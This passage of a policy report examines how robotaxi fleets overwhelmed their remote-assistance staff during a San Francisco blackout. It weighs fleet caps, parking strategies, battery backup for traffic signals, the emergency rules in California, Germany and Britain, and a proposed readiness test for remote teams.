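*FleetAgent* failed on 12.1% of 1,982 test examples, meaning its score was lower than the human-checked score or more than two points higher. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, failed on 13.6% with its best type of input. The gap is small, and Peng and colleagues caution that the comparison with general-purpose models isn't controlled, because the models were prepared differently for the task.

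An error rate of about one in eight might be tolerable in a tool that only suggests which cases people should handle first. It would be more worrying if most of the errors were urgent cases scored too low, but the published rate combines scores that were too low with scores that were too high.

The test conditions were also very different from a blackout. The test used recorded data, with no live fleet or human agents, and judged one car's plan at a time. On its scale, a car waiting safely at a dark signal would presumably score about 5, and so would a hundred cars waiting at other signals, including one with an ambulance stuck two vehicles behind it. The model might warn an agent about a car about to do something dangerous, but a company would need other information to decide which stopped car to release.

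Speed could be a problem too. A score took 4.4 seconds on average on one high-end processor that handled a single request at a time, so scoring 800 cars that way would take almost an hour. Peng and colleagues cut the memory each request needs so that one processor can score many cars together, which should greatly reduce the total time.

### When should a company stop its service?

All the measures above keep the cars in service. Taking them off the road is the surest way to reduce requests, but it also has drawbacks.

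Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune that the December stall looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble, but it is hard to say exactly when that was. One Waymo car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, but the city records a few stalled cars on any Saturday, so one is a poor reason to stop several hundred. By 3 pm, nearly a third of the city had no power, which seems a good enough reason to start cutting back service.

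Waymo said in its defence that it tries to get riders where they are going. This deserves some weight, because a company that cancels every trip at once leaves people on dark streets. CBS News reported that the outage also kept Muni's trains out of their central tunnels, so some riders would have had few other ways home.

Instead of suspending all service, a company could cap the number of cars on the road at what its agents can support. In the example, where each car requests help once every ten minutes of driving, 20 agents can support about 220 cars. To get down to that number, the company would stop new rides, take empty cars off the road first, and let most current trips finish.

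A suspension would have to come quickly, because it takes effect slowly. Cars with passengers keep driving until they arrive, and cars already waiting for remote confirmation stay where they are. In December, the city received the most reports of trouble in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service for two storms in November 2026, first after its cars had already blocked flooded streets and then before the second storm arrived. The first pause began at about 11 am on 18 November. Waymo told riders that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 22 November, Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that the company had agreed to pause ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, as reported by St. Clair (2026) in *SF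 mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. That pause began at 4 am on Monday 23 November and had no end date, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

If a company recalls its fleet at 4 am before a forecast storm, the cars can reach their depots easily because there are few passengers and the roads are empty. Riders then have no service for a day or more, possibly because of a storm that would have caused no trouble. A substation fire comes without warning, but utilities announce the power cuts they make to prevent wildfires, and a company could treat those like a forecast storm.

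A city can also keep robotaxis out of places where they are likely to get stuck. San Francisco now bars them from areas around large events, according to GSMinfo's summary of Fast Company's reporting.

### Park first, return later

Once a company has stopped new rides, it has to decide where the cars should go. Sending them all to a depot creates a second surge of requests, because they cross more dark signals on the way. Suppose each of the 800 cars is 20 minutes from a depot and requests help once every ten minutes. The fleet would send about 1,600 requests, or 80 minutes of work for 20 agents. If each car could park within five minutes instead, the fleet would send about 400 requests, or 20 minutes of work. After the power returned and each car was back to one request every 120 minutes, the same drives to the depot would produce only about 130 requests.

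Depots have limited room at the gate too. If 200 cars reached a depot within ten minutes and staff could take in four a minute, 160 would be left in the street, in a line more than a kilometre long at seven metres per car. This calculation is also illustrative, but Waymo cars did get stuck outside one of the company's depots on the night of the blackout.

It is therefore better to park the cars first and bring them back in stages. Waymo says it did this in December, returning its parked cars "in waves". A company can limit each wave to the number of cars its agents and depots can handle. In the example, 20 agents could support ten returning cars a minute while the signals were still dark, but the depot could take only four, so the company should release four a minute.

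Kerb space is scarce in San Francisco, so a company could arrange in advance to use garages, supermarket car parks or school grounds after hours. Cars should also let their riders out at a safe place before they park and wait, and those with little charge left should return to their depot first if it has power.

### Crews who can reach the cars

Some cars will stay stuck until a person moves them. In the earlier example, ten crews needed almost five hours to retrieve 63 cars, because each job took 45 minutes, including the drive through traffic. If crews waited in the neighbourhoods and travelled by bicycle or on foot, and each job took 15 minutes, they would finish in just over an hour and a half. Crews should also trace each chain of blocked cars to the front and move that car first, since this may free several others.

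Another idea from the supervisors' hearing was for Waymo to partner with a company like DoorDash, whose couriers are already spread around the city, to help stalled cars quickly, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A courier could move a cone or shut a door that a rider left open, but driving the car away would require training, insurance and a safe way to give a stranger control.

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. That training helps when a car is blocking a fire engine and the crew can't wait, but first responders have the least time to spare during a large outage.

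### Keeping the signals lit

A city can prevent many requests by giving its traffic signals backup power. This has become much easier since cities switched to LED lamps. An intersection with LEDs usually draws 400 to 600 watts, and four 12-volt batteries can run it for as long as four to six hours, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's page *Background*.

Larger battery systems last longer. In California, the City of San Rafael has piloted batteries that run a signal normally for up to 12 hours or flash it red for up to 24. ITS International's *Western Systems backs up Oregon traffic at the extremes* reports that another system, in Medford, Oregon, ran for nearly 12 hours under a normal load but just over four under a heavy one. Irving Weekly's *Traffic Signal Battery Backup Program Keeps Drivers And Emergency Services Safe* reports that Irving, Texas, kept signals working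 16 to 18 hours into a winter storm, though the batteries may have recharged if the power came and went.

In San Francisco, a traffic signal that lost power at noon on 20 December would have drained a four-hour battery by 4 pm, an hour before the surge in requests. A 12-hour battery would have lasted until midnight, three hours after most customers had their power back.

Flashing red makes a signal's battery last longer. Drivers can see that they must stop, and a car's cameras can detect the lit lamp, so there is much less reason for the software to request confirmation that the signal is dead. But the intersection still works as an all-way stop and can carry only about half the traffic, or less. Keeping the signal on its normal cycle avoids both the requests and the congestion.

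The US Department of Transportation gives costs from a project that tested backup power for traffic signals after hurricanes. A 10.4-kilowatt-hour lithium battery cost about $16,000 per intersection, including installation, and would run a 500-watt load for about 21 hours. A version with solar power cost $17,000, but its panel covered 223 square feet, which would be hard to fit on a city corner. A propane generator ran the test signals for 51 hours on 45 gallons of fuel.

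SFMTA maintains signals at more than 1,300 intersections. At $16,000 per intersection, batteries for all of them would cost about $21 million. This is only a rough illustration, since San Francisco's prices may be higher, some signals may already have batteries, and all batteries need testing and eventual replacement. The reserve of 65 idle agents would cost about as much in 18 months. The batteries would also help bus passengers, pedestrians and human drivers, who would benefit from a larger remote team only through fewer stalled robotaxis. But taxpayers would have to buy the batteries, while the robotaxi company would pay for the agents.

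Most cities would install backup batteries at only some of their signals. In 2001, Santa Monica chose its 95 most significant intersections for four-hour batteries and left out 70 quieter ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic Signals to Get Battery Backup Systems* (2001). Texas doesn't require batteries and lets each district decide, but TxDOT's *Recommended Practice* cites guidance that most signals linked to railway crossings should have backup power. A city with many robotaxis might also prioritize ambulance routes and large junctions where an all-way stop works badly.

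Portable generators can power some signals during an outage. During the December outage, staff connected them to signals at several confusing or hazardous intersections north of Market Street and stayed to watch over them, according to SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025). San Rafael's system has a generator socket, which should make connecting one quicker. Crews there have also put temporary stop signs at dark signals, after many drivers ignored the all-way-stop rule.

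### Outage data, officers and a direct line

PG&E's public map was useful in December, but it showed customers without power, and robotaxi companies need to know the state of traffic signals. A better feed would list each signal's state (such as working, dark, flashing red or under an officer's control) and the time of the last update. This detail matters more where signals have battery backup, because many may still work in a district without power, and marking the whole district as blacked out would give the cars wrong information about those signals.

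The feed should separate facts from forecasts. A company can protect itself from optimistic estimates like PG&E's by basing its decisions on how many signals are dark now, without counting on an early repair.

Traffic officers keep a large junction moving better than an all-way stop does, but no city has enough of them to cover a large outage. SFMTA's parking control officers directed traffic in shifts, day and night, from Saturday to Monday. If a third of the city's signals had failed, keeping one officer at each of the about 430 affected intersections would have taken about 1,300 shifts a day, at three shifts per intersection. Cities therefore have to send officers where they help most. Because robotaxis can misread officers' gestures, the city could use the feed to route the cars around those junctions.

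The city also needs to reach the company by phone. Mayor Lurie said after the blackout that he wanted "a direct line of communication with us during events like that", according to Axios. He had been exchanging texts with Waymo's co-chief executive, and the company cited this contact as evidence of its cooperation in a statement to the Chronicle, republished by Mass Transit. But texts about individual cars are a poor substitute for a line that dispatchers can use.

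Staffing such a line would be cheap. The 31 calls from dispatchers on 20 December took two hours and 36 minutes in total, including time on hold, over a period of about five hours. That is about half of one person's work. Two people dedicated to the line could probably have answered nearly all of the calls immediately. Mahmood contrasted the longest call, of 53 minutes, with the 30 seconds that a new state law allows.

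Waymo says it has given its hotline staff more training, which should make calls shorter. Keeping the hotline staff separate from the remote agents would help more, because a surge in confirmation requests then couldn't slow the hotline too. The person who answers also needs the authority to move a car to the front of the backlog or send a crew. On 4 July 2026, Waymo had an employee in the city's Emergency Operations Center, but its cars still got stuck for hours.

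The December outage showed that the company and the city should settle these arrangements in advance. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in transport. He and his colleague Matt Wansley had also called for plans for when remote assistants and retrieval crews are overwhelmed. San Francisco's supervisors have since asked Waymo to join a federally funded project in which SFCTA and its counterpart in Contra Costa County will write joint emergency protocols.

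## What do the rules require, and what would show that a fleet is ready?

California gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency call and two minutes to pass on an order to avoid an area, but it sets no deadline for answering a car's own request for help. The state's rules therefore deal with the slow hotline of 20 December 2025 much better than with the backlog of confirmation checks. Germany and Britain have passed laws assigning responsibility for a car with nobody in charge on board, but neither law requires a company to show that its remote team could cope with a citywide outage.

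### What California requires now

The deadlines come from Assembly Bill 1777, a California law passed in 2024, and from regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 and announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency duties took effect on 1 July 2026 and cover driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds, including robotaxis. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the details for commercial fleets. The 72-hour limit in the table appears in a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

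| What the company must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer the emergency hotline | 30 seconds |
| Answer an official who calls through the car's own voice link | 30 seconds |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency geofence | 2 minutes |
| Respond to a police notice of an alleged traffic violation | 72 hours |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending geofences | 30 business days |
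| Answer a car's request for remote assistance | No limit |

The person who answers the hotline must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a call centre that only took messages would not comply. The company also needs remote staff who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The 53-minute call on 20 December, most of it on hold, would clearly break the hotline rule today. Even a company that answered every call within ten seconds could still take half an hour to move the car.

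The geofence rule has a similar gap. According to the DMV's announcement, any car already inside the zone must leave, but the regulation requires the company only to send that instruction within two minutes. A car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal might receive the instruction and stay where it is, because leaving the zone means crossing the intersection. Depending on the circumstances, the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate a zone, but it hasn't explained how it would treat a car that was trying to leave and couldn't.

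A city also has to sign up before the emergency by notifying the company that it wants to send geofences. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. After that, an official can send a geofence by any common means of communication and identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates, so even a small town could take part.

The new deadlines took effect three days before Waymo's cars got stuck around San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. The city said clearing the cars took two hours. A company could have met both deadlines that night and still taken that long. Mayor Lurie afterwards called on the state to tighten its rules.

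### The rules for remote staff

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the requirements for remote staff, which also apply to commercial fleets. A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many agents must be available at a given time. The rule sets no minimum number of agents and no maximum wait, so a company could comply while planning only for ordinary days.

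Agents need a valid driver's licence and certification for each type of request they answer. Remote drivers face stricter conditions, including a DMV permit and three years of licensed driving with few violations. The certification rule is sensible, but it means a company can't assign dark-signal requests to office staff during a blackout unless it has already trained and certified them.

An applicant for a permit must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles don't pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover response times for remote assistance, the average and maximum latency, and how the company tests its plans for responding to incidents. The DMV's examples of such tests include simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. A tabletop exercise might reveal that nobody has the right phone number for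 the fire department, but it can't measure how long cars would wait for an answer if hundreds requested help at once.

The rules largely let the company decide what a car does when it loses its connection. The company must continuously monitor each car and its link, using a redundant communications network, and describe what the car can do if the link fails or degrades. Separately, it must explain how a car will stop safely if its driving system fails, moving clear of the active lanes "to the extent practicable". William Riggs blamed some of the December stalls on a 5G requirement, but the 2026 text doesn't specify what technology the link must use.

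Missy Cummings's proposal for backup remote operations goes further than this, since it would also cover the failure of the remote centre itself.

### What happens when a company falls short

The DMV can now cut the number of cars a company runs in an area, shrink the area, shorten the hours of operation or require a person in each car. It can impose these limits at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which it defines by the likelihood of severe injury. A cap on fleet size would probably help most with a backlog of confirmation requests, because fewer cars send fewer requests, but the DMV would normally impose one after something had gone wrong.

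The police notices look less useful here because each one concerns a traffic violation by a single car. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though he saw some validity in the argument that keeping score is enough to motivate it.

Fleet growth is harder for the DMV to control. A company with a commercial permit needs new approval before adding a new area, road type or vehicle model, extending its hours, or raising its top speed by more than 15 mph. It doesn't need new approval to put more cars of the same model on the same streets. A company could double its fleet in San Francisco without submitting a new safety case, although a blackout would then produce roughly twice as many requests.

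### Two ways to count a stopped car

California's two regulators count stopped cars differently, and neither count measures a backlog well. The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger service, counts stoppage events using a two-minute threshold it adopted in 2024. Companies report the data every quarter.

The DMV counts a "vehicle immobilization" when a car stops in an active travel lane and someone must retrieve it or drive it, either on the scene or remotely. Companies testing driverless cars must report immobilizations every month, with coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres). Applicants for a commercial permit must summarize their immobilizations from the previous 12 months.

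The DMV's definition of an immobilization therefore excludes a car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes, gets its answer and drives off. Over 96% of Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events on 20 December ended with the car driving on, so at most about 64 could have met the definition. A company could do well on this measure while its remote team was far behind on requests. The Commission's measure is too broad, since in practice it can include a car waiting behind a bus.

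Both regulators could fix this by adding one figure, the time each car spent stationary in a traffic lane with a request unanswered.

### Who may see the stoppage data?

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, the judge in the California Public Utilities Commission's rulemaking asked Waymo's lawyer whether the number of cars that stopped in the blackout was confidential. The lawyer said it was. When the judge asked "How?", the lawyer began to explain that Waymo routinely claims confidentiality, according to the transcript, *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the total but said it was not waiving its confidentiality claim over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

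SFMTA wants the Commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads. Planners often base tabletop exercises on what went wrong last time, and the city can't do that without knowing where the cars stopped and for how long. The city also wants to know whether cars regularly get stuck near important sites, or whether a company has put a depot too close to one. SFMTA asked the Commission to decide in advance which kinds of data are public, because ride-hailing companies have fought over similar claims for more than a decade.

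A company has some reason to keep detailed logs private, because the locations could show competitors where its demand is and where its software struggles. That reason is weak for the basic facts of a stop, which anyone on the pavement can see. People also misread raw totals, as they did after the blackout, but this is a reason to publish more, since durations and causes would have prevented the mistake.

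The hearing also showed why a company's own summary isn't enough. Waymo's lawyer told the judge that the company knew of a small number of stops "of short duration" in front of first responders' vehicles. The city later reported the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo was still reviewing its logs in January, and the stop durations in them could show how much of that delay its car caused.

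A workable compromise would be to publish the time, block and duration of every stop in a traffic lane after a delay of a few weeks, while keeping the software's internal data private. City planners could get the same figures sooner if they agreed not to release them.

### What San Francisco asked for

The Commission opened the rulemaking (R.25-08-013) in August 2025 to update its rules for driverless passenger service. The judge's list of questions for the January hearing began with the blackout. Waymo answered that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for this proceeding to address, and listed the improvements it had already made. On 13 February 2026, the city asked for disaster planning to be an early focus. At that point the parties were still arguing over what the rulemaking should cover.

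The city asked the Commission to work with the DMV on five requirements. The table lists them next to the closest provisions in the regulations the DMV adopted in April.

| What the city wants | Nearest provision in the DMV's 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Emergency plans suited to the size of the fleet | The safety case explains how the company responds to incidents |
| Consultation with public agencies on draft plans | The company notifies local authorities and gives first responders a guide to its cars |
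| Number, length and location of stoppages, on request | Companies testing driverless cars report immobilizations to the DMV |
| Joint exercises, on the road if requested | The company describes how it tests its own plans |
| New plans as the fleet or area grows | The company reviews its first responder guide every year |

In each row, the company does something on its own that the city wants it to do jointly or in proportion to its fleet. A company that tests driverless cars must tell the city how many it will use, but the notice required for a commercial service does not include the number, even though a commercial fleet is likely to be far larger.

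Waymo's position is defensible because it had already introduced the outage alert and the blackout flag, and the DMV is arguably better placed to set rules for how cars behave. But the account of those improvements comes from Waymo itself, and neither had been through a second large blackout when the company answered the judge. Koopman has argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with something worse, such as an earthquake.

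The Commission's priorities may also work against the city. Commissioner Matthew Baker, who leads the rulemaking, said his primary concern was the safety of paying passengers. He also wanted to limit the proceeding to a discrete set of issues because the previous proceeding lasted more than a dozen years. In a blackout, a stalled robotaxi mostly harms people outside it, such as bus passengers or someone waiting for an ambulance. Unless the Commission and the DMV agree on which of them is responsible for protecting these people, each could reasonably regard the problem as the other's.

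### Federal law

Federal rules add little on this subject. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require companies to prepare a safety case, as California already does. That would help in an outage only if companies had to show how their remote teams perform when hundreds of cars request confirmation at once.

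### Germany and Britain

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires something very like a confirmation check. Every driverless vehicle must have "technical supervision", meaning a person who can switch off the driving function from outside and approve manoeuvres. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor assesses the proposal and may approve it. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even an approved one.

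Germany requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks. The rule is clear and works well for a single lost connection, but in a blackout that took down the mobile network, it would make every affected car stop at about the same time. Cars that found nowhere to pull over could block the streets, even though their software could have driven on. California has the company describe what its cars will do. This allows a plan in which a car finishes its crossing or drives to a quieter street, but it also allows a worse plan.

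The German law makes the vehicle's keeper responsible for providing supervision. In a case like San Francisco's, the keeper would be the robotaxi company, so the company, not its supervisors, would be responsible for having too few of them. The law doesn't set a number of vehicles per supervisor or a time limit for approving a manoeuvre. But once a vehicle is in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people inside immediately. If 200 occupied cars stopped with 20 supervisors on duty, most passengers would have to wait, and the company would be in breach.

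Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes one company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. On journeys with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The same company may hold both roles. The Act leaves details such as what a car must do when its link fails and how many staff an operator needs to regulations and to the conditions of each authorization or licence. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

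The British approach has an advantage when several things fail together, because the operator is responsible for the response whether the cause was the network, the staff or the road. But this general responsibility gives operators little guidance on how much preparation is enough. Britain does require the authority that grants a permit for a driverless passenger service to consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be substantially affected. San Francisco would probably welcome that rule, since SFMTA has found that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending.

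### Should regulators set a staffing ratio?

A fixed ratio, such as one agent for every 40 cars, would be easy to understand and to check, since an inspector could count the agents and cars on any evening. It would also stop a company from using quiet days to justify cutting its team year after year. Without a ratio, the regulator has to trust a method outsiders can't see, the one the company uses to decide how many agents it needs.

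The right ratio of agents to cars, however, depends on how often cars request confirmation and how long each answer takes. In the earlier example of 800 cars and 20 agents, each agent covers 40 cars. The agents are idle for two-thirds of an ordinary day, but in an outage they have four times as much work as they can do. Handling the outage would take closer to one agent for every nine cars, and most of those agents would have nothing to do for most of the year.

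A ratio would also treat companies alike despite differences in how their cars perform. A company whose cars rarely need help, or wait at the kerb when they do, would need as many agents per car as one whose cars stop in the road every few minutes. A company that improved its software would save nothing on staff. It is unclear, too, what to count when one team serves ten cities, only some agents hold the right certification, and 30 more could log in within half an hour.

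A limit on waiting would be better than a required ratio of remote agents to cars. A regulator could require that, during a specified outage, no car stand in a traffic lane for more than, say, two minutes while waiting for an answer. The company could meet that limit with more agents, fewer requests, shared answers, better parking or a smaller fleet, whichever was cheapest. A ratio might still make sense as a temporary minimum for a company that had missed the limit. The drawback of a limit is that someone has to find out, before the power fails, whether the company can meet it.

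### A readiness test

A test would have to load the remote team, the software and the hotline at the same time, because each can look adequate alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator specifies an outage that darkens a third of a city's signals at 5 pm on a Saturday, with 800 cars on the road and only the agents who would normally be on duty. Test software then sends requests to those agents from simulated cars, using recorded scenes. The test might run as follows:

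1. At the start, requests arrive at the normal rate. Within ten minutes they rise to the rate that the outage would produce.
2. After 20 minutes, real 911 dispatchers begin calling the hotline. One reports an ambulance stuck behind a line of three robotaxis.
3. After 30 minutes, a third of the simulated cars lose their connection, some of them while waiting for an answer.
4. After 40 minutes, the city sends a geofence for an evacuation route.
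5. After an hour, the power returns in some districts, and the test continues until the backlog is gone.

The scenes should include a few working signals that look dark, a police officer whose gestures contradict the usual right-of-way order, and a junction where the right answer is to wait. Otherwise an agent could pass the test by approving everything.

The company should not know the exact date of the test, or it might put twice as many people on duty. But a test can't take all the agents away from real passengers for an hour. One solution is to test a tenth of the team with a tenth of the requests. A small team benefits less from pooling, so its waits should be slightly longer than the full team's, and a pass would be evidence that the full team would pass too. The small test would miss a server that fails only under the full load, but the company could check for that separately with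 automated requests, which don't need agents.

Simulation also can't show whether a real car will get out of the lane after losing its connection. To test this, the company would need to take perhaps ten cars to closed streets, switch off the traffic signals and cut the cars' connection. The city's officers and fire crews could take part, which would come close to the on-road exercises that San Francisco wants.

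The table lists what the test should measure. The pass marks are invented, and a regulator would have to argue about each of them.

| Measure | How to record it | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait | From a car's request until it moves on or leaves the traffic lane | 2 minutes |
| Cars stopped in traffic | Highest share of the fleet standing in a lane and needing help at any one time | 2% |
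| Time to clear an emergency route | From the first call or geofence until the last car is off the route | 5 minutes |
| Wrong crossings | Times a car enters when it should have waited | None in 1,000 |

A company could pass the first three measures by letting every car cross without asking for confirmation, but it would then fail the fourth.

Even 1,000 crossings without an error would show only that the true error rate is below about one in 333, with 95% confidence. This follows from a statistical rule that when n independent trials produce no errors, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate was below one in 5,000, the company would need about 15,000 crossings without an error. At a minute each, these would take 250 hours of agents' time, which is too much for one drill but feasible over a year of training sessions.

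Companies could reasonably object that they would prepare for the specified outage and the next real one would differ, and that simulated drivers are more predictable than real ones, particularly in the dark. A regulator could vary the scenario each year and repeat the test whenever the fleet grew by, say, a quarter. It could also base the first version on the requests that Waymo's cars sent on 20 December, if the company handed over the logs.

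### Why averages and crash rates miss this failure

A fleet's average wait can look excellent even when some requests wait far too long during an outage. Suppose a fleet sends 100,000 requests in a month and agents answer 99,500 of them in five seconds each. The other 500 come during a blackout and wait 20 minutes each. The average wait is about 11 seconds. The 99th percentile, the wait that 99% of requests don't exceed, is still five seconds because only 0.5% of the requests came during the blackout. Of these figures, only the longest wait, 20 minutes, shows the problem.

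Crash rates don't measure how much a fleet blocks traffic. A robotaxi stopped at a dark signal is unlikely to hit anyone, so a fleet could block much of a city during a blackout and still improve its crash rate that evening. Crash rates are also calculated per mile driven over months or years, and a five-hour blackout lasts less than 0.06% of a year. Finally, a thousand errors count the same whether they occur on a thousand different days or within one hour, but they overwhelm the people who have to deal with them only when they occur together.

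A low crash rate doesn't show that a fleet is ready for a large blackout, just as a hospital's good surgical record doesn't show that its generator works. Crash rates still matter more for most purposes, because crashes kill people every day and large blackouts are rare. A regulator with little money should probably look at crashes first.

### Who could require such a test?

The rules in California, Germany and Britain described here do not require a company to pass a test like this. California comes closest because a safety case there must explain how the company tests its response plans, but the company chooses the test and there is no pass mark.

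The DMV may not need a new law to go further. It can already ask permit applicants for any additional information it considers necessary to assess safety. If it restricts a company's fleet, the company must submit data showing how it fixed the problem before the DMV lifts the restriction. Readiness test results would be an obvious part of that data. Companies might dispute whether the DMV's power to request information from applicants covers an exercise involving hundreds of simulated cars and the city's dispatchers.

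Other industries already have this kind of duty. The Federal Aviation Administration requires large US passenger airports, even those with good safety records, to hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least once every three years with the fire crews and other agencies that would respond to a real crash.
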